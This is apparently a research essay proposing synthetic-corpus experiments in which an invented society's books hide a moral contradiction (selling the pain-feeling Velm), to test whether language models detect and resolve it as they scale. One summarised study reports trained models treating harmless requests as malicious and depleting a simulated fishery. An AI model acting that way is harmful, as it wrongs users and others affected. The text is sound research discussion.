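# Planting moral contradictions in synthetic training text to tell capacity limits from structural limits

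## The question these experiments ask

Large language models are programs that learn to write by predicting text, and they pick up the moral assumptions of the people who wrote it along with grammar and facts. If the writers' society broke its own principles without remarking on it, a model may reproduce the breach without comment too. To find out why, researchers could invent a society, write its books with a known moral contradiction in them, and train models on those books alone, changing the size of the model, the amount of text and the kind of training one at a time.

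In an invented society, jurists write that nobody may sell a being that feels pain. Physicians, in other books, describe how a creature called the Velm feels pain. Everyone else treats the Velm as goods. Merchants price them, clerks insure them, and fathers leave them to their children. No author discusses the law, the medicine and the trade together. Someone then trains a language model only on these books and asks it whether a merchant may sell a Velm.

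The model might quote a price, cite the jurists and call the sale unlawful, or do either depending on whether the question is worded like a law book or a market notice. Its training data includes the law and the pain of the Velm, but not the conclusion that follows from them. Many people consider the outcome obvious in advance. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* gives the popular version of this view, that language models can only output text based on their training data. Even if that is true, a model may or may not be able to supply the missing conclusion.

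### How a model learns from text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, outlines how developers make such models by deep learning. Data pass through layers of connected nodes, and when the output is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that are usually counted to measure its size. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters.

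Pretraining, the first stage of training, repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token the author actually wrote more likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that these probabilities depend implicitly on the values that guided the authors.

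A little arithmetic shows what the exercise favours. Suppose that authors discuss the sale of a Velm many times, and that in a fraction *q* of those passages the next word amounts to "yes, it is allowed". If the model gives that word the probability *p*, its average penalty (the loss) over these passages is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. If 98 passages in 100 approve of the sale, the best possible prediction is 98% approval. Passages about selling beings that feel pain, with no mention of Velm, get the same treatment separately; perhaps one in 100 approves, and the best prediction there is 1%. Anyone who knows that Velm feel pain will see that the two answers clash. The loss is nevertheless at its minimum for both, because nothing in the formula connects them. (The same weights do produce both predictions, which gives the other side of the argument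 something to work with.)

Giving each answer the probability with which it occurs in the training text is called frequency matching. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, turns the idea into an exact yardstick. In the main corpora of that study each mathematical problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and the quantity of interest is

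share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false*ᵢ*)),

where the sum runs over every wrong solution that the error-writing program could have produced for that problem. A frequency-matching model scores exactly 0.5. Summing over all the wrong solutions is essential. If an error can take *N* forms, a frequency matcher gives the correct solution 0.5 and each wrong one only 0.5/*N*, so the correct solution beats any single rival although the model has no preference for truth whatever.

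Testing a model on the Velm can lead to the same mistake. Suppose condemnations and approvals are equally common, but jurists condemn in one fixed phrase while merchants approve in five different ones. A model that favored neither side would still rank the condemnation first, and a careless tester would conclude that it had moral principles.

Frequency matching only covers questions that the training text answers. Nobody in the invented society asks whether the Velm trade violates the law on pain, so the model has no frequency to match, and its answer depends on how it extends what it has learned.

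A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers. In this chain of thought, the model predicts each step from the text so far, including the earlier steps. For the Velm, the chain would be short: the law forbids the sale of beings that feel pain, Velm feel pain, so the law forbids the sale of Velm. Developers strengthen this ability through reasoning training, a stage after pretraining in which the model learns from worked examples or from rewards for good answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models with more data and computing power, while recent ones have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation when the model is used. An experiment that only enlarged the model would therefore leave out much of what distinguishes current systems from those of a few years ago.

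### Detecting a contradiction and resolving it

A latent moral contradiction is a conflict between a principle and a practice that both appear in the training text, though no document states the conflict. Breaking a rule isn't enough, since a thief can agree that theft is wrong. The Velm trade qualifies because the society's writers treat the sales as permitted, even though their own law and medicine together imply that they aren't.

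A model detects the conflict when it recognises, in what it writes, that one cannot uphold both the principle and the practice. To resolve the conflict, the model must also take a stable position that removes it and apply that position to new cases. It could condemn the trade, or it could amend the law to protect only some of the beings that feel pain. Either counts as a resolution, even though the first is kinder. A model has not resolved the conflict if it agrees, when someone points out the conflict, that selling Velm is unlawful, but drafts a bill of sale for one two questions later.

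Chatbots already behave like this outside morality. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) describes tests in which some chatbots admitted that they had answered the same question inconsistently, but then corrected themselves differently from one exchange to the next. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat and Singh (2026) found a related inconsistency in moral cases in a subset of the models they examined. They call it moral decoupling, a systematic mismatch between the moral justification a model states and the action it chooses. Such a model could state the law on pain and still choose to sell the Velm.

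A resolution must also be stable, so a firm answer that the next speaker can change does not count. The full title of *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes models as "decisive but pliable" after training on moral arguments for which they provide the reward.

### Two explanations for the same failure

Suppose the model approves the sale and, when asked, finds no conflict. This may be a capacity limit, a failure that disappears when the model gets more parameters, more text or more computation. A small model may not have retained what the physicians wrote, or may have retained it but be unable to combine it with the law. The failure may instead be a structural limit, which remains however large the model is, because the training objective or the data does nothing to correct it.

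Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, sketch how a structural limit could arise. Wikipedia and Reddit differ in style and may contradict each other on facts. A model can use style as a cue to predict each source well, and so generate statements that contradict each other. A larger model would, if anything, be better at telling the styles apart. On the Velm books, it would cite the law in the jurists' style and quote prices in the merchants' style, and it would predict the text very well.

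Developers can expect larger models to overcome a capacity limit, but a structural limit will remain unless they change the training text or the objective. The concern extends from invented societies to real ones, and *ProgressGym* (2024) warns that models trained on present-day text may entrench today's moral blind spots.

Early measurements could not separate capacity limits from structural limits. *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that two previous papers had found very limited consistency in language models, but the largest models they tested had 100 million parameters in one paper and 1 billion in the other. At those sizes, a lack of capacity could explain the result.

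One model can also have both limits. Scaling up might enable it to detect the conflict, since that takes two premises and a single inference, but not to resolve it, since most of the text still treats the trade as normal. An experiment therefore has to score detection and resolution separately. Whether a limit is structural also depends on the training method. If reasoning training removed a failure that no amount of scaling in pretraining had fixed, it would be a limit of pretraining, not of language models in general.

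### Why real text cannot settle the matter

Models trained only on historical text reproduce the prejudices of their period, as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports for models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Such text would be easier to use than an invented society. These models show that the problem is real, but they are much less useful for finding its cause.

Nobody can list all the contradictions in a real body of text. The blind spots that *ProgressGym* warns about are by definition missing from any list made now. A tester can therefore score a model only on conflicts that somebody has already noticed, and those are the most likely to have been argued over in print.

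Real text also contains dissenters. Some eighteenth-century writers attacked slavery, and some who blamed slavery itself for the condition of the enslaved still opposed immediate emancipation. If a model trained on that century's books condemns slavery, it may have drawn the conclusion from the period's principles or it may be repeating a pamphlet, and the output looks the same either way. The same ambiguity arises if the model wavers, because it may have failed to resolve the conflict or it may be imitating authors who wavered.

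Another difficulty is that larger models are often trained on more text. Elazar and colleagues ran into a version of this when they compared four models trained on increasing amounts of text. They measured consistency by how often a model gave the same answer to differently worded questions about the same fact.

| Training text (tokens) | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37.1% | 11.2% |
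| 10 million | 29.8% | 17.3% |
| 100 million | 31.5% | 22.1% |
| 1 billion | 50.6% | 38.0% |

The model trained on the least text was more consistent than the next two. It also had far fewer parameters than the others, a difference Elazar and colleagues single out as potentially crucial. The comparison cannot show whether the odd result came from the amount of text or the size of the model.

Even sound consistency scores have a further weakness for this purpose. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to existing models and compared their answers across paraphrases, related questions, translations and question formats. Large models were about as consistent as the human participants, or more so. This result is more favourable than the earlier work cited in *Incoherent by Design?* (2026),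 in which leading models gave different answers to moral questions with the same meaning.

Neither finding bears on latent contradictions. A model that approved of selling Velm however the question was phrased and in every language would score as fully consistent on that question. Elazar and colleagues illustrate this with a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a type of fact. The baseline is 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

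A synthetic corpus, which is training text written by a program or a model to a specification, removes these obstacles. Its designers know each contradiction because they planted it, they can leave out every dissenter, and they can increase the size of either the model or the corpus while holding the other fixed. Synthetic text is less realistic, however, and the full specification of the Velm world has to address that.

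### Whether anyone has run the experiment

Searches of the published literature up to October 2026 found no study that plants a latent moral contradiction in training text and then separately varies model size, the text and reasoning training. The evidence therefore comes from experiments that test only parts of this design.

Krestnikov's study is the closest. It trains models of 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters from scratch on text whose contradictions are known exactly, but those contradictions are mathematical and factual rather than moral. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) also plants conflicting facts, in a set of 3,000 synthetic biographies. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) keeps a model at 11.5 million parameters, varies the number of distinct training tokens per parameter, and tracks which learned rules survive. The main rule is grammatical, the use of "she" after a feminine cue.

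*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a LessWrong post, describes adding moral reflections to 10% of the pretraining documents for models with 1.7 billion parameters. The developers planted values in the documents but no contradiction for the model to find.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to the Velm. In the nearest experiment, Krestnikov's corpora give both the right and the wrong solution under the same problem, so the model encounters the conflict directly, thousands of times. But the conflict over the Velm appears only if the model combines a law from one book with an observation from another.

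## Arguments for and against a structural limit

People who expect a structural limit argue that a model could store both the law on pain and the physicians' findings in its weights and never combine them, because combining them would not improve its predictions. People who doubt such a limit can reply that the jurists, the physicians and the merchants all describe one society. A model that predicts all their writing well has probably learned something about the society as a whole, perhaps including where its parts conflict.

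### What prediction rewards

Elazar and colleagues, who suggested that a model can use style to keep contradictory sources apart, also examined the internal representations their models form when about to fill in an answer, such as the capital of a country. When they grouped these representations by similarity, the groups mostly followed the wording of the question. If the models had organised their representations around knowledge, questions about the same country would have been grouped together regardless of wording. A Velm model that organised its representations by wording would keep the price of a Velm near other prices and far from anything a physician wrote.

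In all but one of the models, though, the strength of the grouping barely correlated with how consistently the model answered, so the grouping doesn't explain the inconsistency.

They also tried to reduce the inconsistency by training BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, further with a penalty whenever two wordings of one question produced different probabilities. They trained on three types of fact and tested on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%. Extra training without the penalty reached 60.9%, so only about half of the gain came from the new objective. On a slightly different set of facts, the larger version of BERT scored 61.1% and the smaller one 58.5%. In these small models, changing the objective and increasing the size each raised consistency by a few points, which is evidence against blaming the inconsistency on only one of them.

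When Elazar and colleagues kept the penalty but dropped the ordinary word-filling exercise, the model's consistency jumped to 80.8% but its accuracy fell to 16.9%.

### The price of an exception

The loss can also be read as a code length, which makes the argument for a structural limit quantitative. If a model gives the next word the probability *p*, a compression program can use the model to store that word in about −log₂ *p* bits. Lowering the model's loss on its training text therefore means shortening the code for that text.

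Now let the invented society contain 40 kinds of beings that feel pain, and let its merchants obey the law for 39 of them and trade only in Velm. (The figures that follow are arithmetic on this invented case, not results from an experiment.) The shortest accurate account of the trade is the law plus one exception. Picking out one group among 40 costs

log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits.

A model that applied the law to everyone would save those bits, but it would predict the Velm documents badly. If it gave the actual practice a probability of only 10% in each of 10,000 documents, those documents would cost

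10,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 33,000 bits.

A model with the exception can predict the practice almost with certainty, so it needs almost no bits to encode the same documents. This saves 3.3 bits per document, so by the second document the model has saved at least as many bits as it takes to encode the exception.

The figure of 5.3 bits for storing the exception is idealized. Ordinary training counts prediction errors, not the length of the rule behind them, and nobody can directly measure what a neural network gives up to store one exception. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the figure. Even if the exception took 1,000 bits to store, it would save that many after about 300 documents.

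Scaling up strengthens this. A million documents would raise the penalty to 3.3 million bits, and a larger model has more room for exceptions. A model with a lower loss therefore keeps the exception in its predictions, provided that the authors make it consistently. Haphazard lapses differ because no short rule predicts them. Krestnikov has measured this difference for mathematical errors.

The result is also narrow. The 33,000 bits measure the loss from mispredicting books in which merchants sell Velm. No book addresses whether the law and the trade are compatible, so training penalises neither answer. A model that has learned "the law, except for the Velm" has both the rule and the exception, which are what it needs to recognise the conflict.

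Written reasoning also matters because it changes the text from which the model predicts. Once a chain of thought states both the law and that Velm feel pain, the model could approve at the 98% rate of passages about selling Velm or at the 1% rate of passages about beings that feel pain. The loss on the training text does not determine which. Reasoning training goes further because it can reward the conclusion regardless of how closely the answer resembles a merchant's book. A developer who rewarded valid inferences about contracts might end up with a model that condemns the sale of Velm only when it reasons before answering, and otherwise quotes a price.

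So the arithmetic is good evidence about what a model will write by default, but not about what it could work out.

### The web of truth

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, summarized the optimistic view in an April 2024 podcast interview. He said that true things are all connected, "whereas lies are kind of disconnected and don't fit into the web". In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) quotes the remark and works out what would have to hold for it to be right.

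Truths would have to be both consistent (free of contradictions) and coherent (some of them give reasons for others). Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which someone draws a single x in a grid of nine squares and lists facts about it: it is not in the first row, not in the third row, not in the third column, not in the last square of the middle row, and so on. If we remove "not in the third column", the rest of the list still implies it, because the x must be in the middle row but not in that row's last square.

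A learner could restore missing truths in the same way, and could use the same connections to find falsehoods. Queloz compares this to a detective whose witnesses have colluded. Their story may be internally consistent, but it is likely to eventually contradict something the detective knows for certain.

This may be encouraging for the Velm case, since the unstated conclusion follows from the law and the medicine just as the missing fact follows from the rest of the list, and researchers have trained models that outperform the sources they learned from, at least where answers are easy to check. But the merchants aren't lying. If a merchant records that a Velm sold for twelve coins, it did. The prices, insurance policies and wills agree with one another and with the facts, and the physicians' findings contradict none of them. A model has something to correct only if "this sale is permitted"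 can also be true or false, and if such truths fit together as facts about a grid do.

Queloz also doubts whether training leads models to use these connections. He grants that a model may learn to track consistency even though the training objective does not require it, because coherence with the preceding text helps predict the next word. In his reading of the evidence, pretraining produces only a rudimentary sensitivity to consistency, which works within a sentence or a paragraph but breaks down over longer stretches. Later training on human ratings helps somewhat, since raters mark down answers that contradict themselves or the raters' own beliefs.

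He therefore distinguishes giving a consistent answer from using consistency to reach one. A model could defend the Velm trade in well-ordered paragraphs without comparing the merchants' books with the physicians'. His review covers pretraining, imitation of good examples and reward from human ratings. Rewards for correct reasoning might change his conclusion, but that would have to be tested by experiment.

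*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) puts much more weight on capacity. It describes a moral problem by the computation it demands in two dimensions. Moral breadth is the range of beings that count as morally relevant, and moral depth is the amount of inference needed to evaluate how those beings affect one another. An agent with limited resources has to trade breadth against depth. The Velm question needs some of both, since the model must count the Velm among the beings that matter and connect the law with the medicine. A small model might manage either one alone but not both together.

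Kanwal and colleagues conclude from this framework that moral alignment in artificial systems depends on scaling and allocating the capacity for moral reasoning, not on directly imitating human judgements. Because this conclusion requires allocation as well as scale, someone who believes in a structural limit can agree that scaling supplies the capacity and still deny that next-token training would allocate any of it to the Velm.

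### How people have noticed such conflicts

Philosophers have an older reason to think that a learner can move beyond the morality of its society. People also learn morality from flawed societies, and some of them have noticed the flaws.

Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), traces this to the practice of giving reasons. Someone who defends an action to others has to offer a reason they can also accept, and such reasons tend to apply more widely than the speaker planned. A man who says that nobody may hurt his neighbour because it causes pain has also given a reason not to hurt strangers or animals.

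John Rawls described a more general method, reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares general principles with firm judgements about particular cases and adjusts whichever seems less secure until the two fit. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, in *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), argue that ordinary people do something similar without any theory. Campbell and Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning. People notice that they judge two cases differently, look for a morally relevant difference, and feel pressure to change one judgement if they find none.

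A clerk in the invented society could do this. He insures sales of Velm every week but would refuse to insure the sale of any other creature that feels pain, and one day he asks himself what the difference is. His education only has to contain the two cases and the habit of comparing them, not the answer.

This tradition rules out the strong claim that nobody who learned from a society's own books and customs could find its contradictions. It is much less clear how far this applies to language models. The clerk feels pain himself, may have met a Velm, and may have a friend who insists on an explanation. A model in pretraining has only text, and nobody asks it to justify anything. It might learn the habit of comparing cases if the books show people doing so on other subjects. Reasoning training could also require it to justify its conclusions.

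History shows that even people do not always use their capacity to notice moral contradictions. Societies that professed equality kept slaves for generations, though many of their members could reason well. When such societies did change, revolt, war and economic interest contributed alongside argument. Proponents of a structural limit make a similar claim about models.

### Whether moral truths fit together

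Reflective equilibrium assumes that a person can make their principles and judgements fit together, and that this fit is worth having. Queloz questions whether moral truth allows that.

1. Where truths form a system, a learner can use the truths it has to fill gaps and correct errors.
2. There are many distinct values, and they don't all reduce to one master value such as utility.
3. Some of them conflict by their nature. Truthfulness and kindness, or liberty and equality, would pull apart even if time and money were unlimited.
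4. No common unit and no fixed ranking settles these conflicts. People can still have good reasons for preferring one value in a given situation, but the reasons depend on the situation.
5. Truths about values therefore need not form a consistent and coherent whole.
6. To that extent, a language model cannot use consistency to complete or correct what it has learned about values, as it could in principle with geography.

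Steps two through five come from value pluralism, which Queloz takes mainly from Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams. He supports them with a comparison to geography. Statements about where Paris and Prague lie have to agree because they describe one Earth. Moral outlooks come from many traditions that history mixed together, and Queloz sees no reason to expect the result to be consistent.

The argument implies that a conflict between values, unlike one between factual beliefs, may not come from a mistake. If two beliefs about geography conflict, somebody has made a mistake, and a careful person trusts both less until they find it. But someone who lies to spare a friend's feelings can still believe that honesty matters, and that belief shows in their regret or a later apology.

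A utilitarian would reject the second step of Queloz's argument, and a Kantian the third, since both traditions hold that real moral demands never ultimately conflict. Queloz acknowledges this and makes his conclusion conditional throughout, saying that values will be harder for models to learn insofar as they lack a system. How far we can rely on the conclusion depends on a dispute in ethics that no experiment on language models will settle.

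Even if the pluralists are right, their argument applies only to resolving the Velm problem, where the model has to decide what should give way. Pluralism doesn't affect detection, because what the jurists and physicians wrote logically implies that the law covers the Velm, whether or not values form a system.

The Velm trade also lacks the usual signs of a real conflict between values. Nobody in the books regrets a sale or apologises for one, because nobody has noticed any reason against it. A pluralist can therefore call the trade an oversight.

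Still, training a model on moral questions with a consistency penalty like the one Elazar and colleagues tried would push it to remove conflicts that perhaps ought to stay. Queloz makes a similar complaint about a project that extracted norms from a language model and then filtered them for consistency. He is less critical of Kaleido, a model built to keep conflicts visible. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido generates a hundred considerations, removes the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and scores whether each of the rest supports or opposes the action. This comes close to detecting conflicts without resolving them. But its developers trained it on considerations written by GPT-4, so its relevance scores mostly reflect what GPT-4 would have been likely to mention.

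Queloz also argues that the more values conflict, the more a decision depends on the person who has to make it. Someone choosing between philosophy and consulting can list every consideration and still has to ask which ones matter more to them, and no adviser can answer that for them. According to Queloz's summary, Leuenberger (2025) uses this point in a commentary, *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, to argue against advisers tailored to one user and in favour of generalist ones. In his reply, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) develops her line of thought and adds that the lack of system limits generalist advisers as well.

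Their exchange is about advice to individuals, and a model trained on the Velm books advises nobody in particular, but the exchange is still relevant to scoring. If the pluralists are right, there may be no single correct resolution to compare the model's with. Testers can still check whether its position is stable, but they can't mark it wrong just for choosing a remedy they dislike.

### Three ways to remove the contradiction

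Logic tells the clerk that something has to go. It does not tell him what. He has three options.

- He can drop the practice and hold that nobody may sell a Velm.
- He can drop the principle and hold that the law on pain was a mistake, so that people may sell any creature they like.
- He can find or invent a relevant difference. Perhaps the law was only ever meant for creatures that can speak, or perhaps the pain of the Velm is not real pain.

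All three restore consistency, and real societies have found many versions of the third. Defenders of slavery, for example, wrote extensively to argue that the enslaved were different. A model trained on a society's books might well learn to handle awkward cases the same way.

The code-length example shows why simplicity may not lead a model to the right answer. An account on which the law never applied to the Velm takes about 5 bits and predicts every book correctly. As a description of the society, "nobody may sell a being that feels pain, except a Velm" is short, accurate and free of contradiction. Queloz notes that consistency is easy to achieve by adding qualifications, as when ancient astronomers patched their system with ever more epicycles. The exception has no reason behind it, but that would count against it only for a model that favors coherence as well as consistency.

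Human readers tend to feel that dropping the practice is the honest option and that the invented difference is an excuse. They are probably right about the Velm. But this feeling assumes that the jurists express the society's values and that the merchants fell short of them, an assumption found nowhere in the books.

### Separating values from errors

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) studied a formal version of this problem in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They treat everything a person does as a policy π and explain it with two parts. A reward function *R* describes what the person wants. A planner *p* describes how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes. The explanation fits when

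*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*. Many different pairs fit equally well. Applied to the Velm books, they include these:

- The society wants to spare every being that feels pain, and its planner fails when it comes to the Velm.
- The society wants exactly what it does, and its planner is perfect.
- The society wants the opposite of what it does, and its planner always picks the worst available action.

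All three explanations predict the same books, so more books of the same kind cannot separate them. Most people would choose the explanation with the failing planner and reject the perverse one, but simplicity doesn't justify that choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the wants. They prove that explanations with a perfect or a perfectly perverse planner are never more than a fixed amount longer than the shortest explanation that fits. They also argue that the explanation with the failing planner is probably longer than these, because it has to spell out the mistakes as well as the wants. An observer needs extra assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and behaviour alone doesn't supply them.

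The Velm books record only behaviour, even though the jurists state their values outright, because writing a law is also something people do. A reader who treats the law as the value and the trade as the error, rather than the reverse, has to assume that people mean what they write in law books more than what they do in markets.

The theorem covers only what can be inferred from behaviour and simplicity, and a language model may have other evidence. Books contain apologies, retractions and rulings that judges overturned for ignoring a statute. A model could learn from enough such passages that written law outranks custom, and apply that to the Velm. Developers can also supply the missing assumption. Queloz mentions the possibility of giving special weight to authoritative sources to break ties between equally coherent accounts. If the developers choose the jurists, the contradiction is resolved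 in favour of freeing the Velm, but by the developers rather than the model.

Underdetermination is therefore an unusual structural limit. It doesn't stop a model from detecting a contradiction or settling on an answer, but neither the model's size nor more text of the same kind explains why it settled on that answer rather than another.

### What each view predicts

The views differ most clearly in what they predict about reasoning training for a model that has stopped improving with size. If next-token prediction is the obstacle, reasoning training could help such a model detect the conflict without being made larger. If capacity is the obstacle, the same training should help large models more than small ones. A flat score is evidence of a structural limit only if it is a real plateau rather than slow progress, and telling the two apart requires testing models over a wide range of sizes.

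Underdetermination predicts that models differing only in their random starting weights could all detect the conflict but resolve it differently, some by freeing the Velm and others by rewriting the law. An average score would hide these differences.

| View | Larger model | More text of the same kind | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity limit | Detection rises, and resolution follows | Both rise, mostly while the model has not yet learned the law and the medicine well | Both rise, more in large models than in small ones |
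| Structural limit of next-token prediction | Default answers follow the practice more closely; detection levels off | Default answers follow the practice more closely; detection does not rise | Detection can rise with no change in size; default answers may still follow the practice |
| Underdetermined values | Detection may rise; the choice of remedy varies between training runs | No remedy gains on the others | The remedy becomes stable, but depends on what the examples or rewards favour |

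## Building an artificial world with a hidden moral contradiction

Testing these predictions requires books from the invented society, about a million if a model is to learn language from them alone. Nobody has yet built the Velm world specified here, and its counts are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. But researchers have built most of its parts for other purposes, and their experience settles several design details.

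### From a list of beings to a million documents

The designer starts by listing the kinds of beings, 40 that feel pain and 20 that feel nothing. Without those 20, every being in the books would feel pain, and a model could not learn that the law depends on it. Each kind also gets six other properties, including diet, size, habitat and whether it can speak. One of the kinds that feel pain, the Orrin, gets the same properties as the Velm. If a trained model later defends the Velm trade by citing a difference between the two, it must have made that difference up.

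Next comes the principle. "No one shall sell a being that feels pain" names no kind of being and allows no exception.

The designer then decides how merchants treat each kind. Merchants hire the beings that feel pain and pay them wages, and they sell the beings that feel nothing. After finishing all the descriptions, the designer picks one of the 40 kinds at random, in this case the Velm, and has the merchants sell it instead. Picking this late keeps the designer from writing the descriptions with the exception in mind. Velm sales also have to look permitted, so merchants auction Velm in public, a market warden stamps each bill of sale, and courts enforce wills that leave Velm to the owner's children.

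A model or a program then turns the plan into documents.

| Documents | Sample sentence | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes, legal commentaries, schoolbooks on law | No one shall sell a being that feels pain, whoever owns the land it lives on. | 20,000 |
| Natural histories, physicians' notes, travellers' letters | A Velm feels pain when frost splits its feet, and warm oil relieves it. | 120,000 (2,000 for each of 60 kinds) |
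| Ledgers, auction notices, wills, insurance policies, household letters | Sold at Tarn, three Velm, twelve coins each, bill stamped by the warden. | 600,000 (10,000 for each of 60 kinds) |
| Recipes, weather diaries, toll disputes and other everyday writing | Carts over two tons pay the toll. The miller's weighs three, so he pays. | 260,000 |

For the Orrin, a typical ledger entry would read "Paid the Orrin four coins for a week of carrying salt."

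Every kind of being gets the same number of documents, so a model should learn about the Velm as well as it learns about the others. The 10,000 documents about Velm sales sit among 200,000 about lawful sales of painless beings, so a Velm in an auction notice does not stand out. The toll disputes are included to show people applying a general rule to a particular case on subjects unrelated to the trade.

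A million documents averaging 300 words each come to 300 million words, or roughly 400 million tokens. For *TF1-EN-3M*, Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2025) used a small open model to write three million children's fables of about 250 words each for $405. At that rate, a million documents of similar length would cost about $135, before any checking or rewriting.

Their method also suits the Velm world. They divided a fable into six slots (character, trait, setting, conflict, resolution and moral) and wrote 100 options for each, which gives a trillion (100⁶) possible combinations. They sampled at random, removed duplicates, thinned out overly common pairings of conflict and moral, and evened out how often each slot appeared. The Velm designer would do the same with towns, seasons, professions and events. If Velm sales happened mostly in one town, a model could learn about the town instead of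 the Velm.

### Writing the same document for several worlds

The main world needs control worlds that differ from it only in the planted fact. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) show how to do this on a large scale in *Social Priors*. To test whether what a model reads about the users of AI assistants changes how it treats people, they created four worlds, in which people use assistants mainly to help others, exploit others, pursue their own legitimate goals, or simply get a task done.

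1. From public reports on AI use they compiled 1,675 combinations of field, role and task. They kept the 1,625 that made sense in all four worlds.
2. They described each world in about 450 words on a common plan and listed 20 parallel facts for each.
3. They drew up a blueprint for every set of four documents, fixing the scenario, the length, the names and the type of document. There were 30 types, from policy briefs to podcast transcripts.
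4. A model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, wrote one outline per blueprint without knowing the world, leaving a slot for the user's purpose. It then wrote and revised four documents from the outline, one per world.

Kumar and colleagues added names to the blueprint because the model had invented its own in a pilot run, and one made-up person appeared in more than half of all the documents. They assigned each set an author, other people, an organisation, a city and a date. Without assigned names, a Velm corpus might have the same merchant selling Velm in thousands of ledgers, and a model could learn to associate the trade with him.

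They also distinguished documents that assert the main finding from documents that presuppose it. All the Velm trade documents have to presuppose it, because an auction notice that argued for the sale would raise the question of whether the sale is justified, which no author in this society asks.

After checks and balancing for length, each world had 12,358 training documents, or about 11 million words. Kumar and colleagues then continued training copies of an existing model, Qwen3-32B, on these documents. The copies came to accept their own world's account of users, and their behavior changed too. Copies trained on the exploitative world saw bad intent in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. In a game about trust, they sent $0.08 of a possible $10 to a person with a record of exploiting others, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. When one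 of them managed a simulated fishery with four copies without the further training, the fish ran out within the year in all 15 runs. When a copy from the helpful world took its place, the fish lasted the year in 14 of 15 runs.

A second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, gave largely similar results, though not in every game. This is good evidence that a model can learn what a society is like from matched worlds, and that what it learns affects its behaviour. The experiment did not test hidden contradictions, because the prompts required every document to make its message unmistakable.

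### Keeping the law, the pain and the trade apart

The Velm corpus has the opposite requirement. Legal texts may not name any kind of being, natural histories may not mention sales, and trade documents may not mention pain. A keyword search can find the obvious violations, but it will miss a merchant's letter in which a Velm whimpers at auction. A second model therefore has to read every document and report which of the three subjects it contains. It should also reject any document that calls the Velm trade lawful or makes excuses for it, because a defence reveals the conflict just as an accusation does.

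Kumar and colleagues had a judging model read all 53,760 documents without telling it which world each came from. It almost always named the intended world and made only four confident mistakes. In a separate pass, it looked for contradictions with the world's 20 facts. Simple programs caught repeated openings and overused names. If one document in a set of four failed, the researchers regenerated all four with new names, and they dropped the set if it kept failing. Otherwise, the failures could have made one world's documents systematically different from another's.

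The same model wrote and judged the text, which is the weak point. A model from another family, Qwen3.5-27B, rechecked 500 documents and agreed about the world every time. This is reassuring, but the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), which would mean some 70 misjudged documents among the 12,000 about Velm. Hints of pain in a merchant's letter are also harder to spot than a message meant to be obvious. A model from a second family should therefore check all 12,000, and people should read a sample.

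Training can also put separate documents side by side. Nadăș, Dioșan and Pișcoran (2026), in *TF3-RO-50M*, joined their training fables into one long stream and cut it into blocks of 2,048 tokens, as many developers do to save computing time. Each block would hold about five Velm documents. If the order were random, about 150 blocks would contain both a legal text and a description of the Velm's pain, and about five of those would also contain a Velm sale, giving the model all the premises at once. The training program can prevent this by blocking the model from using one document to predict the next.

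### Five control worlds

A model trained on the main world may or may not call the sale of Velm unlawful. Either result has several possible explanations, and each control world tests one of them.

| Control world | What changes | Documents to rewrite | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | Merchants hire Velm, as they do the other kinds that feel pain | 10,000 | The model reports a conflict whether or not one exists |
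| Justified exception | The law exempts beings that ask to be sold, and naturalists write that Velm ask | 22,000 | The model objects to anything unusual |
| Neutral fact | The same conflict arises between a law of nature, a bodily trait and field records | 740,000 | The model cannot connect separate documents on any subject |
| Moved exception | Merchants sell the Orrin and hire the Velm | 20,000 | The model reacts to the name "Velm" |
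| Dissent | 100 of the Velm trade documents condemn the trade | 100 | The model copies a few condemnations that the checks missed |

The merchants' books stay the same in the world with a justified exception. Real people might doubt that a request makes such a sale acceptable, but the control only requires that the law recognise the difference and the books state it. If a model still reports a contradiction, it is probably reacting to merchants treating one kind in 40 differently.

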